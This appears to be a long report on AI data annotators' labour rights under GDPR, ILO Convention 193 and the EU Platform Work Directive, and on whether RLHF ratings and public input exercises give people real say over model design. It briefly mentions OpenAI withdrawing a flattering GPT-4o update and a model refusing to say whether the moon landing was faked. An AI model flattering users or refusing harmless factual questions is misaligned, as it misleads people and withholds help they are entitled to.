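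Two complaints went to Austria's data-protection authority and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with a main office in the EU usually deals with a single lead regulator (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). According to the complaints, Scale has no such office, so each worker complained in their own country. The regulators could therefore reach different conclusions. None had ruled by early November, and noyb gave no date for a decision.

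Much of the case may depend on consent, which the GDPR requires to be freely given. Someone who needs the money may not feel free to refuse a face scan. Scale claims a "legitimate interest", rather than consent, as the basis for its separate screen-monitoring tool, and a regulator must weigh that interest against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on projects that require it.

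The complaint about unanswered requests could prove the most useful to other annotators. A worker who obtained her records might learn how many hours the platform had logged and why it had closed her account. She could use this in a claim for unpaid wages or misclassification.

### ILO Convention No. 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first binding international standard for platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The American vote matters for annotation because 20 of the 30 suppliers Silva identified are headquartered in the United States.

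The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a person or company that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, online or in person, at a client's request. A platform worker is anyone who does such work, whatever their employment status. Human Rights Watch names data labelling among the jobs the convention covers. A government may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if covering them would cause serious problems, but it must first consult employers and unions and later explain its reasons to the ILO.

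The convention's pay protections are strongest for employees. Governments must ensure that employees receive at least any applicable minimum wage and compensation for their expenses, in line with national law. For other platform workers, governments need only "give consideration" to similar measures. All platform workers must receive what they are owed in full and on time, along with clear information about deductions. The convention sets no pay rate and does not mention time spent waiting for tasks, so an annotator paid only for completed tasks could receive everything she is owed and still not be paid for hours of waiting.

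Social security also depends on employment status. Platform workers must have access to it on terms at least as good as other workers with the same status have. A self-employed annotator would therefore gain no sick pay in a country where self-employed people have none.

The rules on automated management apply to contractors as well as employees. Before someone starts work, the platform must tell her whether it uses software to monitor or evaluate her or make decisions about her work, and how the software affects her conditions. If an automated decision seriously harms her access to work, she can ask for a written explanation. She can ask for a review if an automated decision withholds her money or suspends her account, and the platform must involve people appropriately in the process.

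These rights could have helped the Outlier worker in India find out which policy he had supposedly broken, but they would not necessarily have restored his account. The convention forbids suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds but does not list acceptable grounds, so a platform could still suspend people for low accuracy scores if national law allowed it.

The convention binds only the states that ratify it. It comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it could not come into force before June 2027. Each state that ratifies later is bound twelve months after its own ratification. The ILO had also planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

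Supporters see the broad definition of a worker as the convention's main achievement, because a platform cannot avoid all its duties by calling everyone a contractor. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* points out that it does not settle the disputes over pay, social protection and employment status. Governments must ensure that workers have the correct status, "guided mainly by the facts" of the work and the pay, but they have considerable room to decide what those facts mean.

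### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's directive, which member states' governments adopted in October 2024, addresses employment status more directly. *Zero for 27* (2026), a Thoughts of European blog post about the delays in applying the directive, describes its central rule as a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves that she is self-employed.

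Suppose an Outlier annotator in Milan claims to be an employee. She could cite the screen images and automated penalties as evidence of control. If a court found this sufficient, Scale would have to show that she was running her own business, perhaps by pointing to her freedom to choose her hours. If the remaining evidence was evenly balanced, she would win. Without the presumption, she would normally have to prove the whole case.

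The directive also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This protects annotators from intrusive monitoring but could complicate research into whether strain affects their feedback.

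A directive generally gives workers no claim against a private company until their country has put it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so with this one by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver count reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only Four Countries Complied by the Deadline") (Haász, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before, listed three, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had applied parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some governments intend to use the process to weaken existing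 labour law.

Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints, only Italy met the deadline. The annotator in Milan could therefore try to use the presumption now, while one doing the same tasks in Vienna would have to rely on existing Austrian law.

### A freelancer and an outsourced employee

The table covers two hypothetical people who compare chatbot answers. One is a freelancer who finds her tasks on a platform, and the other is an employee of an outsourcing firm that an AI developer has hired. The table assumes that both live in a country that has ratified the convention, made no exclusions and put the directive into national law.

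| | Freelance annotator | Employee of an outsourcing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ILO convention cover her? | Yes | Only if her firm counts as a platform or supplies workers to one |
| Does it guarantee her a minimum wage? | No, unless she proves she is an employee | Yes, if it covers her, though she probably has one already |
| What if she loses her work? | She can request an explanation and review of an automated decision | She has the same rights if it covers her, and otherwise relies on ordinary employment law |
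| Does the EU presumption help her? | Yes, if the platform controls her work | Very little, since she is already an employee |

The new rules therefore apply mainly to freelancers. Whether they also cover employees depends on how the firm organises its work. If a team leader hands out tasks in an office, as at the firm Miceli and colleagues visited in Buenos Aires, the firm does not look much like a platform. If software assigns each item, scores the answers and decides who gets more work, the firm might meet the ILO's definition even though its workers have ordinary employment contracts.

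An outsourcing firm may count as an "intermediary" if there is a platform further up the chain. Governments that permit intermediaries must divide the legal duties between the intermediary and the platform. The convention does not clearly cover an AI developer that sends work directly to an outsourcing firm and makes no automated decisions about the workers. The disputes at GlobalLogic and Sama involved a similar arrangement, in which a technology company could say that the workers had another employer.

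Employment status alone does not solve this problem. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026), an article about German food delivery, supports a ban on subcontracted labour, which would require platforms to employ their couriers directly. Neither the convention nor the directive bans subcontracting. Even such a ban would make Scale the employer of the people on Outlier, while OpenAI or Google would remain a client.

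Annotators' legal protection depends as much on their country as on their contract. The directive covers work done in the EU, so it does not help an annotator in Nairobi whose labels train a chatbot that Europeans use. The convention could help her if Kenya ratified it, but enforcing it against an American platform with no Kenyan office might be difficult.

### Influence over the model

Almost everything these workers have demanded concerns the terms of their work. The Appen raters won higher pay, Covalen's strikers wanted recognition and better leave, and the noyb complaints are about workers' own data. The convention likewise requires platforms to tell annotators about the software used to manage them, but not about the software they are helping to build. It also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which a platform might cite to keep the client's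 name and plans secret.

The right to have a suspension reviewed comes closer to giving workers influence over the model. Gonzalo, one of the Venezuelan workers Miceli and Posada interviewed, disagreed with a client who would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful. If a platform had suspended him for labelling it as hateful, he could have asked for a review and explained why he thought the client was wrong. A sympathetic reviewer might have restored his account, but the client could still have kept its definition, in which case the model would have learned that the phrase was acceptable.

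Collective bargaining could go further. The convention protects it for all platform workers and does not limit the subjects they may raise. A union could ask for the right to know what a project is for, to refuse certain tasks without losing other work, or to send objections about the guidelines to the client. The Kenyan association's campaign against secrecy agreements could make such demands easier, since people cannot easily object to a project they cannot discuss. But to change what the model learns, the union would need an agreement that binds the AI developer as well as the supplier. Otherwise the developer could move the work to a supplier whose annotators had not made the same demands.

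## Does paid feedback count as participation in AI design?

Annotators' judgements change how a model behaves, but annotators rarely help decide what a company builds, whom it is for or what rules it should follow. Scholars who count any contribution to a system as participation include annotators, while those who think participation requires some power over decisions mostly do not.

### What participation means

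The best-known account of the difference comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she defined participation as power and ranked eight practices by how much power they gave people.

| Rungs, from the top down | Arnstein's name for the group | What people can do |
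|---|---|---|
| Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Citizen power | Run a programme, hold most of the votes, or negotiate with officials |
| Placation, consultation, informing | Tokenism | Advise, give opinions or hear about plans, while officials decide |
| Therapy, manipulation | Non-participation | Receive treatment or persuasion that officials present as involvement |

Arnstein called consultation on its own a "sham", because it gives people no assurance that their views will count. Consultation can still change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. But this happened because the planners were willing to change their minds, which the residents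 could not have forced them to do.

Paying people does not determine how much power they have. Arnstein observed that officials could employ poor people at any of the eight rungs of her ladder of participation, either to use their knowledge or to keep them quiet. Some residents were so tired of surveys that they demanded a fee for each interview. The fee would have paid for their time but given them no more say over what officials did with the answers.

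Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation in machine learning. Participation as work includes paid labelling as well as the photographs, web pages and clicks that people supply without necessarily knowing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues consider this very hard to achieve in a company that sells AI products.

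Sloane and colleagues call labelling a form of participation because they want companies to recognise it as labour, with consent, fair pay and a way to opt out. They do not mean that labellers have a say. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues use the word more narrowly and warn against confusing participation with labour, consultation or inclusion. They add that people must know they are participating. The two papers disagree much more about what "participation" means than about the position of labellers.

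*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) proposes a newer ladder of participation that also starts with knowledge. It argues that people need enough information before they can give meaningful consent, and must be able to consent before they can have real agency. An annotator whose manager will say only that the work is for "the client" may know enough to accept the job but not enough to decide whether she wants to help build the product.

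In participation-washing, a company exploits the gap between these meanings by describing people's labour in terms that suggest they had power. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the term to a show of inclusion that hides cheap or free annotation work. Hiring annotators is participation-washing only if the company overstates their influence. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that its researchers' preferences had helped to shape InstructGPT. A company would be participation-washing if it hired people in 50 countries to apply its rulebook, then advertised that they had decided how its chatbot behaves.

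### Why RLHF ranks as consultation

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) replaces Arnstein's eight rungs with four modes of participation. Designers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussions of options the designers have defined, create new options with them, or let them own the process and decide its outcome. A project can be in different modes on different dimensions, such as who takes part and what they can change.

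In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) place RLHF in this scheme's "consult" mode on all four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | How RLHF usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Why involve people? | To improve the model by standards the developer has set |
| Scope | Who takes part? | People who can supply a set quantity of judgements, rather than a particular expertise |
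| Form | How do they take part? | Through a single lever, usually the ranking of two answers |
| Stakes | What can they change? | The behaviour of a model that the developer has already pretrained |

The answers on scope and form have become outdated since 2024. Developers now pay lawyers and doctors for their expertise, and rubric writers choose criteria instead of ranking pairs. Suresh and colleagues place a similar activity, in which outside experts probe a model for weaknesses, partly in the "include" mode because developers recruit the experts for what they know and sometimes discuss the findings with them. A professional who writes rubrics arguably fits that mode on scope, and also on form if she can discuss the criteria with the developer. The goal and the stakes have changed much less, because the client still decides what the model is for and can discard any rubric it dislikes.

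Other annotators may not reach even the "consult" mode, which means asking people for their own views. Many guidelines instead require annotators to work out what the company thinks, which Coyne calls role extension. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan worker, had to apply his client's definition of hate speech without being consulted about it.

Many participatory AI projects, like RLHF, give people little say over the system they help to build. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research projects that had used participatory methods to design AI systems. Only eight involved participants in shaping the system's purpose, and only eight let participants influence technical choices such as the type of model or what it should optimise. In 74 projects, the leaders chose who took part. None let participants reject AI as a solution, because the projects were defined as AI projects from the start.

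Delgado and colleagues point out that the scheme does not imply that every project should aim for ownership. A community has little reason to debate whether a photograph shows a police car, but much more reason to want a say in whether the police use the resulting system.

### Choosing the less flirtatious answer

Suppose an annotator believes a companion chatbot should not flirt with teenagers. She sees a message from a user who says he is 15 and two possible replies, one openly flirtatious and the other mildly so. By the time she picks the milder one, the company has already made at least six decisions.

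| Decision | What the company chose | What she might have wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A companion with a romantic manner | A companion that is only ever a friend |
| Users | Anyone aged 13 or over | Adults only |
| Prompts | Mostly messages from adults | Many more tests with teenagers |
| Candidate answers | Two replies that both flirt | A reply that does not flirt |
| Question | "Which reply is more engaging?" | "Which reply is suitable for this user?" |
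| Aggregation | The majority's choice among three annotators | A review whenever anyone has a serious objection |

Her choice records that one reply is better than the other, but not that both are unacceptable. If the company has a gold label for this pair and considers the openly flirtatious reply more engaging, her choice will count as a mistake.

The company could fix some of these problems while still using comparisons, by adding a reply that does not flirt, asking a better question or including a button for rejecting both replies. But no pair of replies can let her choose whether the company sells the chatbot to teenagers or only to adults, however many comparisons she answers.

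In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) found the same difficulty in a system with much higher stakes for its users. From 2011, families in San Francisco ranked the public schools they wanted, and an algorithm matched children to places. The school district hoped this would make access fairer and classrooms more diverse. By 2018 it had voted to redesign the system, partly because schools remained segregated.

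Families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, but they could choose only from existing schools. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they could not ask for by ranking schools. Some parents could not consider distant schools because they had no car and there was no school bus, so their rankings reflected what they could manage as well as what they wanted.

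Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind such systems: that people have fixed preferences among the options, that those preferences express everything relevant about their needs, and that combining them shows what is best for the group. All three were doubtful in San Francisco. Parents formed their preferences by talking to other parents, and White, well-off families tended to favour the same few schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

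The comparison with annotation is imperfect because parents were competing for scarce places for their own children, whereas annotators judge replies to strangers, and a chatbot can give everyone a good reply. But both groups can choose only from the options they are given. Arnstein had described this problem decades earlier. Survey after survey had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else they could ask for. She suspected that playgrounds would have ranked lower if free health insurance had been an option.

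Robertson and Salehi still think preferences can help build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources. They also suggest letting people rank the system's rules as well as its results, and discuss them with each other. For the companion chatbot, that might mean asking annotators which criteria should matter before asking them which reply is better.

### The case for counting feedback as participation

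A defender of paid feedback could reply that these critics overvalue meetings. Many meetings produce a report that nobody acts on, whereas a preference comparison changes the model through training. People often recognise bad behaviour before they can write a rule against it, so examples may capture values that a discussion of principles would miss. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", whereas paid feedback may occupy people for months. It also reaches people who would never attend a workshop.

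The claim about influence is correct, because annotators' preferences can change a product more thoroughly than most public meetings could. Suppose the company does include replies that do not flirt, and 90% of annotators prefer them. If the model originally gave such replies only 1% of the time, then under the tuning formula for two answers it will give them about 8% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and nearly always at β = 0.1.

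But the company, not the annotators, sets β, and the same votes could leave the chatbot flirting in 92% of its replies or in almost none. The company can also throw out the annotators' labels or retrain the model on someone else's. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update was sensible, but it showed that users' ratings can influence a model while the company keeps all the power to decide.

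The claim about unstated values is also partly right. An annotator may recognise flirting without being able to define it. Concrete cases can also be easier to judge than general principles. Suresh and colleagues contrast a teacher who must say whether respect or clarity matters more in a chatbot with one who considers a tutoring tool for her own classroom. The second teacher can draw on what she knows. A pair of replies is similarly concrete, but it usually comes from a stranger's conversation and gives the annotator little information about where the product will be used.

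But a choice between two replies does not always reveal a value. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators answer without having an opinion and others form one on the spot from cues in the task, especially when the question concerns values. In their data, leaving out the least consistent annotators changed average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Even a firm opinion can be hard to interpret. If the annotator picks the milder reply, the company cannot tell whether she objects to flirting, to flirting with a 15-year-old or to one clumsy phrase. A written reason would give the company more information than another choice between replies.

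Reach is the weakest of the three claims. A few dozen people produced most of the feedback behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 models. Today's workforces are much larger, but developers choose workers for their ability to do the job, not because the product will affect them. The companion chatbot's annotators might include no teenagers and few of their parents. A larger group would not necessarily have more power. Arnstein complained that officials measured participation by how many people attended meetings or answered questionnaires.

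The defence therefore shows that feedback is a useful way to express some values and that consultation can have large effects, but not that annotators take part in the decisions that matter most. For that, they or their community need control over the purpose of the work. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. Birhane and colleagues describe how the community then set rules to keep companies from taking the data, and insisted that any technology built with it should primarily benefit Māori. The annotation was ordinary data work, but the people who did it belonged to the community that decided how to use the data.

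### Users who rate answers

Ordinary users also give feedback, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike annotators, they use the product and do not have to follow a client's guidelines, so their ratings might seem closer to participation than paid work does.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users and analyses the feedback buttons. About 76% of respondents had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and 29% had written a comment. Among the 152 who had written comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, well behind improving the system's performance. Only 11% of these commenters said OpenAI had followed up.

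The survey cannot show how common feedback is, because the researchers looked for people who had given it. Three-quarters of respondents were under 35 and more than a quarter had formal training in AI or a related field. The survey also cannot confirm Cooper and Zafiroglu's suggestion that the buttons caused users to concentrate on performance. Users may complain most about wrong answers because those are the problems they encounter most often.

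The analysis of the interface is more persuasive. Each user rated a reply alone, could not see or discuss anyone else's rating, and could not revise a rating after learning more. People who did not use ChatGPT could not rate it at all. For the companion chatbot, this would exclude a mother who worries about her son's conversations with it but has never used it herself. The son might enjoy the flirting and click thumbs-up, which would push the model to flirt more.

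Later evidence suggests that the design of the buttons does matter for serious complaints. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), from a project with eBay, found that 32 of 40 popular products with generative AI features collected feedback. Forms that listed types of problem always included quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers then asked 13 eBay users to report an imaginary problem with a prototype. Some of those with a potentially harmful problem initially skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for another way to report it. It is understandable that someone would not want to report a danger to a child with the same button as a dull answer, but a study of 13 people cannot establish how often this happens.

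Frik and colleagues recommend clearer forms, which they suggest could give users a sense of agency. Better forms would help a company find problems. But a sense of agency is valuable only if users actually have agency, and several participants doubted that anyone would read their comments or act on them. A friendly thank-you message could make this worse by convincing people that they had influenced a decision when they had not.

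In its first statement on GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI said that it starts with principles in its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach models how to apply them. Users therefore help apply standards that OpenAI wrote. They do so without pay, which is why Sloane and colleagues count such contributions as work and argue that companies should ask for consent and offer compensation.

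### Workers, research subjects or members of the public?

Annotators' rights depend on their role, so if they are not really participants in design, it matters what they are instead. Universities disagree about whether crowdworkers in AI research are human subjects, the people whom research ethics rules protect. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, try to settle the question under the Common Rule, the main US regulations on research with people. These regulations bind institutions that take federal money or agree to follow them, so an AI company that does neither can ignore them.

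Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, so workers who supply data are human subjects only if the data are about them. In one experiment, workers received 15 cents for each question they wrote, and some could earn another 15 cents by writing one that fooled a model. The researchers compared the two groups' questions to learn how the arrangement affected workers' behaviour. The data were about the workers, so the workers were human subjects. When workers mark the nouns and verbs in a text to train a model, the data are about language, even though the workers produce them.

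Kaushik and colleagues argue that workers in the second situation are extra members of the research team. Researchers sometimes label data themselves, and nobody considers them subjects of their own study, so crowdworkers who do the same task should not count as subjects either. Otherwise, every research assistant who supplied information for a study would become one of its subjects.

Most preference comparisons are like labelling nouns and verbs, because the company wants to learn which answer is better, not to study the annotators. If it later uses the same choices to study whether strained annotators prefer more comforting replies, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect they do, the annotators become human subjects even though their work has not changed.

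Under some universities' policies, a study of workers that would need an ethics review can avoid one if it is split in two. One team collects the workers' answers and publishes them with anonymous identifiers, and another analyses the workers' behaviour without contacting them. Researchers have, for instance, used published datasets to train models that predict which anonymous worker wrote a text. Kaushik and colleagues propose closing this loophole by requiring a review when researchers release data that others could use to study the workers.

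Being exposed to harm at work does not make someone a human research subject. Workers who try to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies may read disturbing material, but the data may still be about the chatbot. Kaushik and colleagues would protect these workers through employment and workplace safety rules instead of classifying every crowdworker as a research subject. This approach makes sense only if those rules cover the workers, and many annotators are contractors with few such protections.

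The table shows what follows from each status the annotator who objects to flirting might have. She can have more than one at once.

| Status | When it fits | What she can claim | Her say over the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | She supplies judgements to build the product | Fair pay, safe conditions and the freedom to organise | None automatically, though a union could bargain for some |
| Research subject | Researchers study her choices or behaviour | Informed consent and, where the rules apply, an ethics review | She can refuse to take part, but does not set the study's purpose |
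| Member of the public | The product affects her community | Laws and institutions that answer to citizens | A share in deciding what the law allows |

The case for treating annotators as workers is the strongest, because they sell their time and follow instructions. Workers can still have a say in design. Birhane and colleagues recount that participatory design grew partly out of Scandinavian efforts in the 1970s and 1980s to give workers more control over their jobs and the technology they used. Those workers would have to work with the new machines, though, while an annotator may never use the chatbot she trains. She has a good argument for influence over her own guidelines and tasks, but a weaker one for deciding, on behalf of other workers or users, what the product should be.

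Birhane and colleagues describe the members of a democracy as rights-holders, to whom decision-makers must answer, and warn that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. An annotator who believes that chatbots should not flirt with teenagers has a right to hold decision-makers to account because the rules affect the society she lives in, whether or not anyone pays her to compare replies. So do parents and teenagers who never see a comparison, provided they live somewhere with the power to regulate the product. An annotator in Nairobi who trains a chatbot for American teenagers may have no vote on the rules that govern it.

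## What can public input exercises decide that annotators cannot?

The annotator who thought a companion chatbot should not flirt with teenagers could only pick the milder of two flirtatious replies. In a public input exercise, she might have been able to propose a rule against such flirting. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how a model should behave. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers, and OpenAI used them to revise its Model Spec. Neither company let participants decide what a model should be for or whether to build it.

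### A thousand Americans write principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could write the principles for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools did not cover.

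Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could write one. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

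The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that no principle could fulfil. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. The annotator could have submitted "The AI should not flirt with teenagers", but the moderators would probably have removed "The company should not sell this chatbot to teenagers" as irrelevant.

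To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would score 0.70 and fail, although about 89% of all voters support it. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass.

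*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because a group with its own pattern of opinion can block a statement. But if a small minority is spread across both groups, it can't block the statement, which still scores 0.90 when 5% of each group object strongly.

The formula also favours questions on which people already agree. Suresh and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped the more controversial statements, including those on whether an AI should put individual or collective good first. The researchers who ran the exercise also left the model to handle conflicts between principles instead of asking participants what it should do. The exercise therefore let the public add rules that had broad support but gave it no way to settle its disagreements.

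### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues reworded each statement as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public's principles and another on the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. Everything else was the same, including the human comparisons used to train both models to be helpful, so annotators' judgements shaped the public's model too.

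The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

The models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the necessary facts, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principles. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not tell how much the bias scores would vary between training runs.

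Paid annotators from Surge AI, who earned at least $15.50 an hour, also compared the models and found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harm scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With that gap, one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

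Some differences in behaviour were easier to see. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined questions of political opinion more often, so its answers matched the views of every political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

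A representative sample of Americans had thus produced a model that was less representative of American opinion. Huang and colleagues think the principles about impartiality caused this. If so, the model was doing what people had asked. Annotators who chose the political answers they agreed with would probably have had the opposite effect. People can want a chatbot to keep quiet about subjects they have strong opinions about, and a rule can express that wish more directly than a choice between two opinionated answers.

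### From rankings to rules at OpenAI

OpenAI first funded outside teams, through its Democratic Inputs to AI grants, to develop ways of collecting public views. According to Suresh and colleagues, some teams recruited representative samples, while others concentrated on particular places or groups. They used votes, interviews, focus groups and online chat rooms, and some used language models to lead or summarise the discussion. Participants in several projects could talk to each other, unlike Anthropic's voters. But many of the projects gave no explicit guidance on how a developer should use the results.

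For *Collective alignment* (2025), a study OpenAI ran itself, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. A third of them lived in the United States, and all had to read English. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own criteria.

The ranking was almost the same task that InstructGPT's labellers had done, but this time OpenAI used the results to look for faults in its rules.

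To do this, the company had to know how the same answers would rank under its Model Spec. It had a reasoning model apply the document, and the model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with how one model applied the rules. That model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

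OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and tested which changes brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher was better at noticing subtle points, though no researcher could read the responses of a million people this way. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

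The same ranking can support different rules, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether its proposals matched what they meant. Its internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority.

The reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. This was sensible, because someone judging a single reply cannot see what would happen if a million people requested similar ones. It also meant that OpenAI kept the final decision on the subjects where the public was most likely to disagree with it. The company acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts might not give its rules enough legitimacy.

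### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI reused the same data in January for *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which turned the participants' criteria into rubrics for 986 prompts. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, including ones that contradict each other, while the short version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its full rubric includes one criterion for avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another for including relevant Islamic context. The short rubric contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues say short rubrics often reflect the dominant views among participants. They offer the rubrics as a tool for measuring models and studying disagreement, not as rules that OpenAI has adopted. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred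 the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time.

OpenAI keeps control of the Model Spec. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several regular inputs, and OpenAI says it has led to many changes.

In January, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic says many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri complains that the 79-page document neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor incorporates any of its lessons. He describes the 50% overlap between the earlier constitutions as 50% divergence, and argues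 that publishing principles makes a company transparent but does not give it democratic authority.

Abiri's argument about authority does not depend on the experiment's results, since even an excellent constitution would still be the company's. His claim that Anthropic ignored evidence for a better approach is weaker. Many of the differences he mentions, such as the one over accessibility, were matters of emphasis rather than conflicts. The public's model did better on a test of bias, but the experiment did not show that it was better overall.

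In March, Anthropic also published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described what they wanted and feared from AI. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In May, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described the company's discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The study reached far more people than the 2023 experiment, and the discussions allowed more conversation, but neither was a vote on Claude's principles.

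### How different is this from annotation?

The table compares ordinary annotation with the three attempts to involve the public in setting rules.

| | Ordinary annotation | Collective Constitutional AI | Democratic Inputs grants | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of input | Examples, sometimes criteria | Rules | Mostly rules and general views | Examples and criteria, from which OpenAI derived rules |
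| Selection | People who pass the company's tests | US adults matched to the population and familiar with AI | Chosen by each team | English readers in 19 countries |
| Deliberation | Usually none | Votes on other people's statements, but no discussion | Discussion in some projects | None, though participants gave written reasons |
| Pay | Hourly wages or a fee per task | Survey recruits; the paper's main text gives no rate | OpenAI paid the teams | OpenAI's account gives no rate |
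| Binding force | None | The top statements went into an experimental model | None | None; internal reviewers decided |
| Feedback to participants | Scores and corrections, but rarely the effect on the model | A published paper and data | Depended on the team | A published account and data, but no check of the final proposals |

None of the columns includes a decision about a model's purpose or whether to build it. The main advantage of the public exercises is that participants could propose or influence a general rule, though the professionals who write rubrics also set criteria. A lawyer's rubric covers fewer situations than a constitution, but it may affect training more directly than a proposal that still has to pass an internal review.

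Public exercises can also be very brief. If each vote took ten seconds, Anthropic's participants would have spent less than seven minutes voting, while some annotators work on a model for months. The companies also designed the exercises. Anthropic chose the opening statements, the moderation rules and the cutoff, and OpenAI chose the prompts and wrote or generated the answers.

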